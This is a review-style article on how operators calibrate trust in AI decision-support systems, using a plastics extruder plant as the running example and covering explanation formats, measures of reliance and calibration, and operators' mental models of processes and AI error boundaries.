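# Trust calibration in operators of AI decision-support systems: how explanations let people check advice and learn from it

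## Operators, AI advice and the two uses of an explanation

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a system to how well the system performs. It matters most where someone has to act on advice that is usually right but sometimes wrong. Decision-support systems are software that gives this kind of advice. They recommend an action or a judgement and leave the decision to a person. In a factory, that person is typically an operator, who runs a machine or a process and is responsible for what it does during the shift. Drivers, pilots and call-centre staff can also be operators in this sense.

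Many of these systems now use machine learning to derive recommendations from past data, and nobody wrote the reasoning down in advance. An operator who gets a surprising recommendation can follow it blindly or ignore it, and ignoring it is often safer for the operator personally. Michael Heider points out in *Disentangling the model selection tasks for improved explainability* (2025) that people with responsibility tend to be wary of using such systems because whoever relies on a wrong prediction takes the blame for it.

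An explanation, shown with a recommendation, gives the reasons for it. It could help operators in two ways. They can check the advice by comparing the reasons with what they already know. If they know too little to do that, they can learn something about the machine. Heider's group at the University of Augsburg proposed both uses after interviews at a German plastics manufacturer, whose extruder is a useful example because the operator's task is easy to picture.

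### The extruder and four levels of assistance

The company, REHAU, produces edge bands, the plastic strips that cover the cut edges of furniture boards. An extruder first melts plastic granulate and presses it into shape. As Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2023) describe in *Assessing model requirements for explainable AI*, the band has the right dimensions if the pressure is right, so operators steer by pressure rather than by measuring the shape. Eight adjustable parameters regulate that pressure. Their effects are strongly non-linear, so the same adjustment may have a large effect in one part of the range and almost none in another. Sensors provide further readings, mostly of temperatures in different sections of the machine.

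Cameras can catch some defects automatically, but structural or chemical faults show up only in the laboratory, and people often still have to work out how to reset the machine. That takes experience, which a plant loses whenever a senior operator retires. An earlier paper on the same problem, *SupRB* (2020), therefore proposed a learning system made of readable if-then rules that could directly include operators' knowledge.

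The AI planned for REHAU would learn from sensor readings, product data, the settings used and the quality that resulted. Heider and colleagues distinguish four levels at which it could then work:

1. It predicts the product quality that the operator's own choice of settings will give.
2. It suggests several possible settings, with a predicted quality for each.
3. It sets one configuration and asks the operator to confirm.
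4. It regulates the process automatically, for example when quality drops, and the operator only supervises.

At level 1 the operator has already thought about the problem and gets a second opinion. At level 3 the operator may not have thought about it at all before being asked to confirm. Level 4 leaves the operator no case-by-case decision, so it is not strictly decision support. One plant could run several levels at once, with more autonomy on the parts of a line where a mistake does little damage and the data are good.

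The level of automation probably also changes how much explanation people want. The director of REHAU's Smart Factory department, which handles automation and data science, expected operators to ask for fewer explanations as the system acts more on its own. The director expected process engineers to ask for more, because the operator will know less about what the system configured and why. If that is right, operators will be less interested in the system's reasons when they have done less of the reasoning themselves.

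### Kinds of explanation

The Augsburg group wanted to use a learning classifier system, a type of machine learning whose finished model is a set of if-then rules. In the form that suits the extruder, the "if" part gives an interval for each input, and the "then" part is a simple linear formula:

*if every input x₁ … xₙ lies within its interval, then predicted pressure = c + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ*

An evolutionary search sets the intervals by varying candidate rules and keeping the better ones. When several rules fit the current situation, the system typically averages their predictions, giving more weight to those that have performed better. Each rule can also have its own expected error. This helps an operator decide how far to trust a particular recommendation, since a model that is mediocre overall may be very accurate for the material now in the machine, or the reverse.

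Designers can present the reasons for a recommendation in several forms. Applied to the extruder, with invented details, the main ones look like this:

- An if-then rule states the conditions and the result: if the screw speed is between 40 and 50 turns a minute and the melt is between 190 and 200 degrees, expect a pressure slightly above target.
- Feature importance ranks the inputs by their influence: screw speed accounts for most of the predicted change, one heating zone for most of the rest, and the other settings hardly matter.
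- Similar past cases show the evidence: here are five earlier runs with this material and nearly these settings, and the pressure each one reached.
- A counterfactual names a change that would have altered the advice: had the melt been five degrees cooler, the system would have left the screw speed alone.
- A heatmap colours the parts of an image that counted most, so it would suit a camera inspecting the finished band, where it could mark the patch of surface behind a defect warning.
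- A short text puts the main point in words: lower the screw speed, because the melt is hotter than usual for this material and the pressure is climbing.

How closely such an explanation follows the model's computation depends on the type of model. With a rule-based model, the software can display the rules that produced the recommendation and list the past cases that shaped each rule. With a neural network, a second method usually has to reconstruct the reasons afterwards, and the reconstruction may be inaccurate. The head of REHAU's data lab raised this concern, saying that whether such an explanation helps other staff depends on how accurate the reconstruction is.

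Mendoza, Sabol and Hoffer (2023), in *On the Importance of User Role-Tailored Explanations in Industry 5.0*, plan to approximate an opaque model with a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests. The branches that a case did not take then serve as "what if" explanations. But a large tree overwhelms its reader, and Mendoza and colleagues conclude that a model can be fully transparent and still explain nothing to the person operating the machine.

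### What the interviews found

Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022) first reported the REHAU interviews in *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*. Before anyone built the system, they used the interviews to find out what kind of explanation people wanted. They held a pilot interview with the Smart Factory director and some of the director's staff sitting in, and then four main interviews of about 45 minutes each. The researchers' seven questions included how much explanation each role needs, how many rules a model may contain and what people want to know about its training. The slides they showed are public as *Explainability Requirements in Edge Band Manufacturing* (2022).

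The four main interviewees are identified by letter. A was a process engineer and supervisor in edge-band production who had started as an operator. B had also started as an operator and now headed recycling and plant optimisation in a different branch, which makes window profiles. C ran the company's data lab, where D also worked. The researchers asked them to speak for other roles, including operators, as well as their own.

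They largely agreed on the form of an explanation. A and B said operators prefer two or three sentences of text and have no use for graphs or dashboards. All four ruled out mathematical formulas. B wanted explanations to appear only on request. A and D thought pictures of likely defects, or other information from past production, could help. The model could be as large as necessary, but each recommendation should depend on only a few rules (at most four, according to A), and only three or four inputs should carry much weight in a rule. Mendoza and colleagues, working with a different industrial partner, arrived at a similar design for machine operators, with very concise explanations that open on a click.

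These wishes limit what an operator can check. According to A and B, operators do not need to analyse a rule's conditions if someone can assure them that the rule applies. An operator who reads a three-sentence explanation can notice that a stated reason conflicts with their experience, but can hardly audit the model. Process engineers, by contrast, wanted to examine the complete rule set, which A and D would have limited to 15 to 20 rules for that purpose.

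Opinions differed more on who would ask for explanations. The director thought experienced operators would probably ignore the system and rely on their own knowledge. *Investigating the Impact of Independent Rule Fitnesses in a Learning Classifier System* (2022), a technical paper from the same group, likewise states that experienced operators often prefer their own knowledge to recommendations that contradict it and seem unsubstantiated. But A, B and C thought very experienced people might want more depth than average, either to be convinced or to see how the model found something they had missed. A and B also thought that attitude and motivation matter more than experience.

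The two plants also seemed to differ. Edge-band operators apparently want explanations much more often than window-plant operators, who would ask mainly after a defect or other production problem. Heider and colleagues suggest this is because an edge-band operator typically runs one line, while a window-profile operator sometimes runs several and presumably has less time to read. They concede that the difference may instead lie in the interviewees. That caveat is important because B was the only interviewee who spoke for the window plant.

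### The two claims and their support

Heider and colleagues conclude from these conversations that explanations help operators in two ways. First, operators can check whether a decision is plausible against their mental model, or working idea of how the machine behaves, and this increases their trust in the system. Second, explanations may update that mental model. They consider this especially important for newer and inexperienced operators, who would otherwise depend on a colleague or supervisor for help.

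The interviews support these conclusions only indirectly. The evidence on checking and trust comes from early talks, in which staff told the researchers that transparency was central to trusting the system enough to use it, and from A's opinion that operators trust predictions more when they know more about how the model was created. On learning, A and B said that explanations would let new operators fix problems on their own, and B added that they would consult the system instead of disturbing colleagues and supervisors. But new operators could fix problems on their own for a year by following good instructions and still learn little about extrusion.

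None of the people in the main interviews was a current operator. A and B had done the job earlier in their careers but had since moved into management, and C and D knew operators as colleagues. The participants had no working system to try, so the researchers collected expectations about a future tool and did not measure its effects on trust, decisions or operators' knowledge. They present the study mainly as a template for other companies and warn that the answers may not apply elsewhere.

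Later work has filled only part of this gap. *How to design an LCS to create explainable AI models* (Heider, 2025) reports on a rule-based model trained for the same factory setting. The model met most of the interviewees' requirements and had lower prediction error and fewer rules than a wide selection of mainstream methods. The people concerned largely confirmed that the added explainability improved their trust and would increase use of AI assistance. Heider gives no figures for this and does not compare operators' decisions with and without explanations.

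Even a solid finding that explanations raise trust would not show that they improve calibration. Suppose the system's settings are right in seven cases out of ten, and an operator expects exactly that. If explanations raise the operator's expectation to nine, trust has gone up but calibration has got worse. The operator needs a reason to trust the seven good recommendations more and the three bad ones less. The phrase "check for plausibility" suggests that explanations provide one, but they will do so only if bad recommendations tend to come with reasons that look wrong to the operator.

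A newer survey comes closer to the people who would use such a system, though in a different job. For *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions*, Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) questioned all 11 production planners at the German sites of a large, unnamed manufacturer. Planners decide which jobs run when, and the software searches for good schedules instead of learning from past data. Without additional information, six of the 11 would not trust the software's new plan for repairing a schedule after a missed delivery, and eight would not trust its plan for the daily planning run. For schedule repair, none of them would rely on the software simply because it had performed well before.

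Like the REHAU interviewees, the planners preferred brief explanations. Nine wanted information about the search for a solution to fit into a tooltip, the small box that opens when a user points at an item on screen. Unlike the interviewees, they chose tables most often (eight planners), followed by bullet points (five) and graphs (two). Eight also asked for a detailed description of the algorithms. As at REHAU, these are stated preferences, and planners might act differently at work. Some might accept an unexplained schedule when they are busy, and others might open the tooltip and still approve a bad plan.

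## Trust, reliance and calibration

A planner who does not trust an unexplained schedule may still approve one on a busy morning, without changing their opinion of the software. Research on automation therefore separates how good a system is, how good its user expects it to be, and whether the user follows its advice.

### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs. For the extruder, that means how likely the recommended settings are to give the right pressure, both overall and in the case at hand. Trust is an attitude, the extent to which the operator expects the system to be right when they depend on it. Reliance is a behaviour, whether the operator follows the recommendation.

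The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on people at work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important, even if nobody can monitor or control them. Trust depends partly on how trustworthy the other party seems, which Mayer and colleagues break down into ability (skill in a particular domain), benevolence (goodwill towards the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that this person accepts).

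Ability applies easily to software, but an extruder model has no goodwill, and Mayer and colleagues wrote their definition of trust for parties who seem to act of their own volition. For automation, Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, use performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). Operators can learn about performance from a record of past accuracy. Explanations mainly provide information about process.

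Lee and See treat trust as an attitude rather than a willingness to act, because actions have causes other than trust. They adopt a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Workload and self-confidence can change whether a person relies on the system even when their trust stays the same.

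In Lee and See's example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew trusted the automated navigation system more than its trustworthiness warranted. The system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators trusted automated controllers too little and rejected ones that could have helped them.

Operators can rely on a system without trusting it, or trust it without relying on it. Imagine an extruder operator who thinks the recommended settings are probably wrong. The line is producing scrap, no colleague is free and working out an alternative would take twenty minutes, so the operator presses "confirm". Mayer and colleagues describe a similar case between people, in which an employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm.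 Conversely, Lee and See note that operators who trust an automated function and intend to use it sometimes have no time to switch it on.

Operators can rely on a trustworthy system for reasons that have little to do with its trustworthiness. If a plant requires them to give written reasons for every recommendation they reject, most will probably accept nearly all recommendations. This looks like sound judgement when the software is good, but the operators would keep accepting its recommendations if it got worse.

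Muir did much of the early work on trust in machines. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) had operators supervise a simulated process plant and rate their trust in its automation. The ratings depended mainly on how competent the operators thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even a fault that had no effect on the system's overall performance.

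The details of this account are less certain than the general idea. The open-science group FORRT, in its entry on *Trust in automation. Part II*, lists one replication, from 2021, and records it as failed. In it, undergraduates ran a simulated pasteuriser. Their trust depended throughout on how dependable the plant seemed, and they mostly chose automatic control, unlike the original operators. In both experiments, trust was related to how well people thought the machine worked, but the impressions that mattered most differed.

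### Misuse, disuse and false alarms

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field its terms for the two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is the neglect or under-use of automation. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without regard for the people who must work with the result. Abuse can cause misuse and disuse among operators.

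According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers ignored how rare the problem was when they set the alarm's sensitivity. In an invented example, a camera inspects 10,000 sections of edge band, 100 of them defective. It flags 95% of the defective sections and, by mistake, 5% of the sound ones. The result is 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is real. Yet the camera classifies 95% of all sections correctly, and more than 99.9% of the sections it doesn't flag are sound.

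An operator who starts to ignore these alarms will miss defects, but their low opinion of the alarms is accurate. They would be wrong to hold the same opinion of the camera when it raises no alarm, so no single level of trust in the camera can be right for both cases.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and the system's capabilities. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities over-trust, and trust that falls short of them distrust.

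Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when trust varies little across a wide range of capability. Suppose the extruder's recommendations are right in 95% of jobs with one material, 75% with another and 55% with a third, and the plant runs all three equally often. The table shows what percentage of recommendations three imaginary operators expect to be correct.

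| Material | System is right | Undiscerning operator | Wary operator | Well-informed operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95% | 77% | 75% | 95% |
| Recycled | 75% | 75% | 55% | 75% |
| New supplier | 55% | 73% | 35% | 55% |
| Average | 75% | 75% | 55% | 75% |

The undiscerning operator's average trust exactly matches the system's average capability, but trust varies by only 4 points while capability varies by 40. This operator therefore over-trusts the system with the new supplier's material and distrusts it with the standard material. The wary operator has excellent resolution but poor calibration, because every expectation is 20 points too low.

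Specificity is how closely a person's trust is tied to a system's individual functions and to its capability at a given moment. With high functional specificity, an operator trusts each function to a different degree, such as the system's advice on screw speed and its advice on temperature, or the camera's alarms and the absence of alarms. With high temporal specificity, trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability. It drops when a sensor starts to drift and recovers after someone replaces it. With low temporal specificity, trust reflects only long-term changes.

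Discrimination, which is finer still, is the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones case by case. The well-informed operator knows that 55% of the recommendations for the new supplier's material are right, but may not know which ones. The operator's model of the AI includes general knowledge of where the system fails, but judging a single recommendation requires evidence about the case itself, such as an implausible sensor reading or a stated reason that makes no sense for this machine.

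### Why the right average is not enough

Suppose an aid recommends one of two options in each of 100 choices and is right in 80. Two operators know this figure, and both accept 80 recommendations. One picks the 80 at random, so on average 64 of them will be right and 16 wrong. The other is selective and accepts 76 right recommendations and 4 wrong ones.

With only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation means choosing the right option, and rejecting a right one means choosing the wrong option. The results are therefore as follows:

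| | Random operator | Selective operator | Always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 64 | 76 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| **Correct decisions** | **68** | **92** | **80** |

Both operators are perfectly calibrated to the aid's average reliability, and both follow its advice exactly as often as it is right. The random operator still does worse than someone who accepts all its advice without checking it.

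The general formula is

*share of correct decisions = p × h + (1 − p) × c*

where *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, *h* is the share of right recommendations the operator accepts, and *c* is the share of wrong recommendations the operator rejects. For the random operator this gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. For the selective operator it gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.92.

To do better than blind acceptance, an operator must reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. This becomes harder as the aid becomes more accurate. If the aid is right in 95 of 100 choices, an operator who catches all five errors but also rejects six good recommendations makes 94 correct decisions, one fewer than by accepting everything.

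Choosing settings for the extruder is harder than making a two-way choice, because an operator who correctly rejects a bad combination of eight settings still has to find a good one.

### Measuring trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers on calibration. Sixteen of them used the same validated questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale, and some others used a single question. Several questionnaires distinguish trust in a system's performance, process and purpose, but few researchers analyse the three separately.

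Questionnaires record what people say about a system, which may differ from what they do with it. The answers are also hard to compare with the system's accuracy. If an operator rates their trust in a system at 5.6 out of 7 and the system is right 80% of the time, nobody can tell from those two numbers whether the operator trusts it too much.

Researchers often get round this by giving some participants a reliable system and others an unreliable one, and calling trust calibrated if the reliable system gets higher ratings. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this is only a relative measure, as participants could tell the systems apart and still overestimate both. Other researchers vary a system's reliability and calculate how closely trust follows it, but people whose trust follows closely may still overreact to each change.

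Researchers can also compare behaviour with an ideal. In one experiment in the survey, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the experimenters could work out how many images a participant should delegate. Delegating 18 counted as over-trust in one condition, and delegating only 10 as under-trust. But Wischnewski and colleagues point out that participants might have delegated more just to save themselves work.

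All three methods at least relate trust to what the system can do. Many studies report only that trust rose, for instance that it was higher in a group that saw explanations than in one that did not. Wischnewski and colleagues excluded these studies from their survey because a rise in trust alone doesn't show whether the trust is warranted. The same is true of the rise reported at the extruder plant.

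A rise in trust could still be an improvement where people start out trusting a system too little, which Wischnewski and colleagues suspect is common in healthcare. To show that the rise was an improvement, a study would have to measure both the initial trust and the system's accuracy.

### Measuring reliance

Measures of reliance are based on what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used such measures to find out whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Eight reported the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the advice. Eight reported the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. Neither measure takes account of whether the advice was right, so the random and selective operators both have an agreement fraction of 80%.

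For numerical advice, researchers can measure reliance with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the system's. An operator who first expects a pressure of 180 bar, sees a prediction of 200 and settles on 195 has moved three quarters of the way, whether or not the prediction was right.

Sixteen of the 22 experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions. Accuracy distinguishes the random operator (68%) from the selective one (92%), but it does not show whether an operator followed too much bad advice or rejected too much good advice. Two rates from signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out signals from noise, measure these errors separately. If a right recommendation counts as the signal, the hit rate is the share of right recommendations accepted (*h* in the formula above), and the correct-rejection rate is the share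 of wrong ones rejected (*c*). The random operator has a hit rate of 80% and a correct-rejection rate of 20%, compared with 95% and 80% for the selective operator.

The theory also combines the two rates into one measure of discrimination:

*d′ = z(h) − z(1 − c)*

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The random operator's *d′* is zero because this operator accepts right and wrong recommendations equally often. The selective operator's *d′* is about 2.5. An operator who becomes more willing to accept all advice will raise both *h* and 1 − *c*, but *d′* can stay the same. In practice, *d′* is hard to estimate precisely for good systems because they make few errors. With 20 wrong recommendations, a single decision shifts the correct-rejection rate by five percentage points.

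Hit and correct-rejection rates also don't show what the operator would have decided without the advice. An expert who never looks at the advice could still agree with 76 correct recommendations and 4 wrong ones. That expert would have the same rates as the selective operator, who let the advice change some decisions.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two relative measures in 2023 to deal with this problem, and ten of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review use at least one of them. Participants first decide alone, then see the system's advice and make a final decision. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong initial decisions that participants correct when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right initial decisions that they keep when the advice is wrong.

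Suppose the selective operator was initially wrong in 20 of the 80 cases with right advice, and switched in 16 of them. In the 20 cases with wrong advice, the operator was initially right in 18 and held firm in 16. The comparison with the expert then looks like this:

| Measure | Selective operator | Expert who ignores the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the advice | 78 | 92 |
| Correct final decisions | 92 | 92 |
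| Agreement fraction | 80% | 80% |
| Hit rate | 95% | 95% |
| Correct-rejection rate | 80% | 80% |
| Switch fraction | 18 of 38 (47%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 16 of 18 (89%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |

The relative measures show that the advice helped only the selective operator. But they leave out every case in which the person's first decision matched the advice, including those in which both were wrong. Cabitza and colleagues include these cases in a scheme with eight combinations of first decision, advice and final decision. Two of the 22 experiments follow this scheme.

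The relative measures also require a first decision, and having to make one may change how people treat the advice. They therefore suit level 1 on the extruder, where the operator chooses settings first. At level 3, asking the operator for a first choice would make it a different job.

None of these counts reflects how serious an error is. Guo and colleagues' decision-theoretic measure (2024) does, by comparing reliance with an optimal benchmark. According to Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, the measure assumes that the values of the possible outcomes are known and that the decision-maker is rational and updates beliefs by the rules of probability.

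The best policy depends on the information available to the operator. If the random operator could not tell good recommendations from bad, the best policy was to accept all of them and get 80 right, so the operator lost 12 correct decisions by rejecting too many. If the operator had enough information to spot every error, the best possible score was 100 and 80 was the right number of recommendations to accept, so all 32 lost decisions came from choosing the wrong ones to accept. A researcher cannot choose between these diagnoses without knowing what the operator could have worked out.

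### Is calibrated trust the same as appropriate reliance?

Some researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as almost the same thing. In *The more you know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) describe calibrated trust as trust that exactly matches a system's capabilities and performance, as shown by people neither misusing nor disusing the system. Lee and See likewise expect calibrated trust to lead to appropriate use, although they stress that trust does not completely determine reliance. Benk and Sokol consider the two distinct concepts but find that researchers measure them in much the same way, typically by changing how trustworthy a system is and recording how often people follow it.

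The case for keeping them apart is stronger. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) distinguishes three causes of bad reliance. Operators may not realise they can choose between automatic and manual control, may misjudge how useful each would be, or may knowingly choose the worse option. Better calibration would help with misjudgements but would not stop a tired operator from confirming settings they already believe to be wrong.

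Appropriate reliance also depends on the consequences of errors and the operator's own skill. Suppose following a wrong recommendation does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. To minimize expected harm, an operator should then follow a recommendation only if the chance that it is right exceeds 90%. If an aid is right 80% of the time and there is no further evidence about the case, an operator with perfectly calibrated trust should reject its recommendation. The same operator should accept it if both errors are equally harmful. An operator who is right in 90% of cases without help, however, has little reason to defer to that aid.

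Behaviour may still be a reasonable measure of trust in a laboratory, where all errors are equally serious and nobody is in a hurry. This is less clear in an industrial plant. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among their 96 papers, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used laypeople or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay.

A more basic difficulty, according to Benk and Sokol, is that calibration requires someone to be able to establish whether a recommendation was right. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool for advice at a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but distance was a poor basis for the decision. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for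 well-defined problems but object to it where the goals and options are uncertain. They object to Guo and colleagues' measure for the same reason, arguing that it works only once the decision problem is settled.

The extruder mostly meets their condition, because the target pressure is known and the laboratory can test the finished band. But when an operator rejects a recommendation, its settings normally go untried, so production records alone cannot show whether the operator was right.

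## Mental models of the process and of the AI

Operators have to judge a recommendation in advance, using what they already know about the machine and the software. Psychologists call the part of this knowledge that produces expectations a mental model.

In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), Norman argues that people form mental models of whatever they interact with and use them to explain and predict its behaviour. He distinguishes these from conceptual models, which are the accurate and complete accounts that designers or teachers draw up. Mental models are usually incomplete and change as people use or forget a system. They can also be wrong and still work. Norman watched experienced users of pocket calculators press the "clear" button several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. The habit took little effort and saved them from having to remember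 which calculators needed clearing.

Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, define a mental model as what allows a person to describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what it is doing now, and predict what it will do next. An extruder operator uses one to work out why the pressure has changed and what will happen if they slow the screw. Rouse and Morris admit that this definition is close to "knowledge" in general, so the concept may add little. The concept is most useful for asking which kinds of knowledge help people do a job.

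### What a model adds to the steps

Most people can use a telephone without knowing how the network operates. Kieras and Bovair (1983) use this example in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* to show that understanding a device may be unnecessary, then report two experiments on when such understanding helps.

In the first, 40 people learned ten procedures for a small control panel with switches, buttons and lights. Two procedures were for normal operation and eight for malfunctions, and the aim was always to make one light flash. Half learned the steps by rote. The other half first learned a story from *Star Trek*, in which the panel fires a spaceship's weapon. Power flows through a booster into two accumulators, and either of them can supply the weapon. This group then had the same training in the steps as the first.

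The group with the model needed an average of 194 seconds of training per procedure, compared with 270 for the rote group. A week later, it carried out 78% of procedures correctly, compared with 71% for the rote group. Kieras and Bovair had put unnecessary steps into some procedures. After a week, the model group left these out in 48% of the trials where this was possible, and the rote group in 16%. However, learning the model took 1,141 seconds, and the faster training saved only about 760, so the model improved later memory and efficiency but did not shorten training overall.

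In the second experiment, ten people had to discover the procedures themselves. Those who knew the model took an average of 7.4 actions to find a seven-action procedure. Four of the five who didn't know it first found a different, five-action procedure, and they took 26. By the end, both groups were about equally efficient. Trial and error also worked, but on an extruder every failed trial can produce scrap.

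Kieras and Bovair conclude that a model helps if people can derive the right actions from it, even if it is superficial, as the *Star Trek* story was. Kieras adds in a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, that a device's overall function and the principles behind it are unimportant for this purpose. An extruder operator will probably gain more from knowing which heating zone affects the pressure than from learning the physics of molten plastic.

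Older research on industrial training supports this. Rouse and Morris cite five studies of process control in which teaching theory did not improve performance and sometimes made it worse. In a study of electronics troubleshooting, people performed worst immediately after training, when they knew the most theory. Three years later, they performed better despite knowing less theory.

A mental model can also cause mistakes. In the first experiment, failing to press the firing button accounted for 28% of the model group's errors and 5% of the rote group's. People in the model group failed to press it because they wrongly concluded that the device could not work. In one malfunction, a lit indicator implied that the weapon itself was broken, so switching accumulators was pointless, but most people in both groups switched anyway. A week later, 11% of the model group and 21% of the rote group handled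 this case correctly.

### Two models and four kinds of operator

Heider and colleagues claim that explanations update an operator's mental model. This could mean the operator's model of the process or their model of the AI, and either can improve without the other. The process model covers how the extruder's temperature, screw speed and material affect the pressure. The model of the AI covers what the software can do, which data it uses and where it fails.

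In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) similarly distinguish knowledge of a task from knowledge of one's teammates, including AI systems. They describe knowledge of teammates as less stable because it depends on who or what is in the team. A software update can change an AI system's recommendations overnight, while an extruder will probably behave much the same next month as it does today.

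The system in the earlier example is right in 95% of jobs with standard material and 55% of jobs with a new supplier's material. Four operators might use it as follows.

An operator with good mental models of the process and the AI knows that the new material flows differently and that the software has little data about it. They confirm most recommendations for standard material after a glance and examine the others closely enough to correct the bad ones. They may still miss an error that fits both models, such as one caused by a faulty sensor whose reading looks normal.

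An operator with a good mental model of the process and a poor one of the AI could recognise many bad settings but does not know when to look for them. If they think the software is equally reliable everywhere, then in a busy hour they may confirm a bad recommendation that they would have caught with a little attention. If one bad run has convinced them that the software is useless, they will reject good advice for standard material.

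A newcomer may have a poor model of the process but a good model of the AI, perhaps because a colleague has warned them about the new supplier. They know the advice is doubtful but cannot tell the 55 good recommendations from the 45 bad ones. If they reject all 100, they lose the good ones and must find settings on their own with little knowledge of the process, so their best choice is often to call someone for help.

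An operator with poor mental models of both the process and the AI has no basis for judging a recommendation or the situation in which it is given. They may follow every recommendation or none. When the band comes out wrong, they can't tell whether the advice, the material or the machine caused the problem, so they learn little from the failure.

Explanations differ in which model they can improve. The table applies this to the forms described earlier, and adds confidence scores.

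| Information shown | What it can add to the process model | What it can add to the model of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| If-then rule | The pressure to expect under certain conditions | Where the rule applies and, if shown, its expected error |
| Feature importance | Which settings matter, but often not in which direction | Which inputs the recommendation depends on |
| Similar past cases | What happened in real runs | How much relevant evidence the software has |
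| Counterfactual | The effect of a change, if the software has learned it correctly | How close the case was to different advice |
| Heatmap | Where to look for a defect | Whether the software used the band or the background |
| Short text | A cause and a remedy | Little, unless the text mentions doubts |
| Confidence score | Nothing | How likely this recommendation is to be right |

Of these explanations, only past cases directly show what the machine did. The others describe what the software calculated, which an operator can easily mistake for a fact about the machine. For example, if a plant has always run a difficult material at night, the software may wrongly learn that night shifts need a slower screw. A newcomer might add this to their model of the process, while an experienced operator would recognise it as a fault in the software and so improve their model of the AI. Separate experiments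 test whether operators do learn the process from explanations.

### The error boundary

The most useful thing to know about an AI system is often where it goes wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls this the system's error boundary, the line between the cases it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. A person who knows the boundary can decide when to accept a recommendation and when to override it.

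A related paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), expresses a user's model of the AI as a function:

*m: x → {T, F}*

Here *x* is a case, such as a job with a certain material and certain sensor readings. The function assigns *x* the value T if the user trusts the AI to get the case right, and F if not. A perfect model would assign T to exactly the cases the AI gets right, but users have to build their models from limited experience.

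Bansal and colleagues examined three properties that affect how well people manage this. The first two belong to the boundary and the third to the task:

- Parsimony is how simply someone can describe the boundary. "Wrong with the new supplier's material" is simpler than "wrong with the new supplier's material if the melt is cool and the screw is fast".
- Stochasticity is how far errors depend on chance. If the software fails with the new material every time, the boundary is sharp. If it fails in 45% of those jobs, the boundary is blurred.
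- Dimensionality is the number of features that describe a case. With more features, there are more places to look for the cause of an error.

Experiments showed that people form accurate mental models of an AI when the boundary between its correct and incorrect advice is simple and consistent and the task has few features. They also showed that accurate models improve the joint performance of person and AI.

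Operators can struggle to identify the conditions that cause the software's errors because there are so many possibilities. With eight features, each either high or low, there are 16 possible single conditions, 112 combinations of two and 448 of three. Chance can also hide the errors. If the software is right in 55% of jobs with a new material, an operator who runs it on three such jobs has a 17% chance (0.55³) of seeing no error.

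*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a user study in which participants played a combat game with an AI that the researchers had rigged to fail in specific situations. One version failed if an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. People who understood the flaw made better choices about when to use the AI, and could also position their own units to lure enemies out of that quadrant. An extruder operator could similarly avoid conditions in which the software is unreliable. The paper suggests that people may get better results working with a simpler, more consistent AI than with a more capable but unpredictable one.

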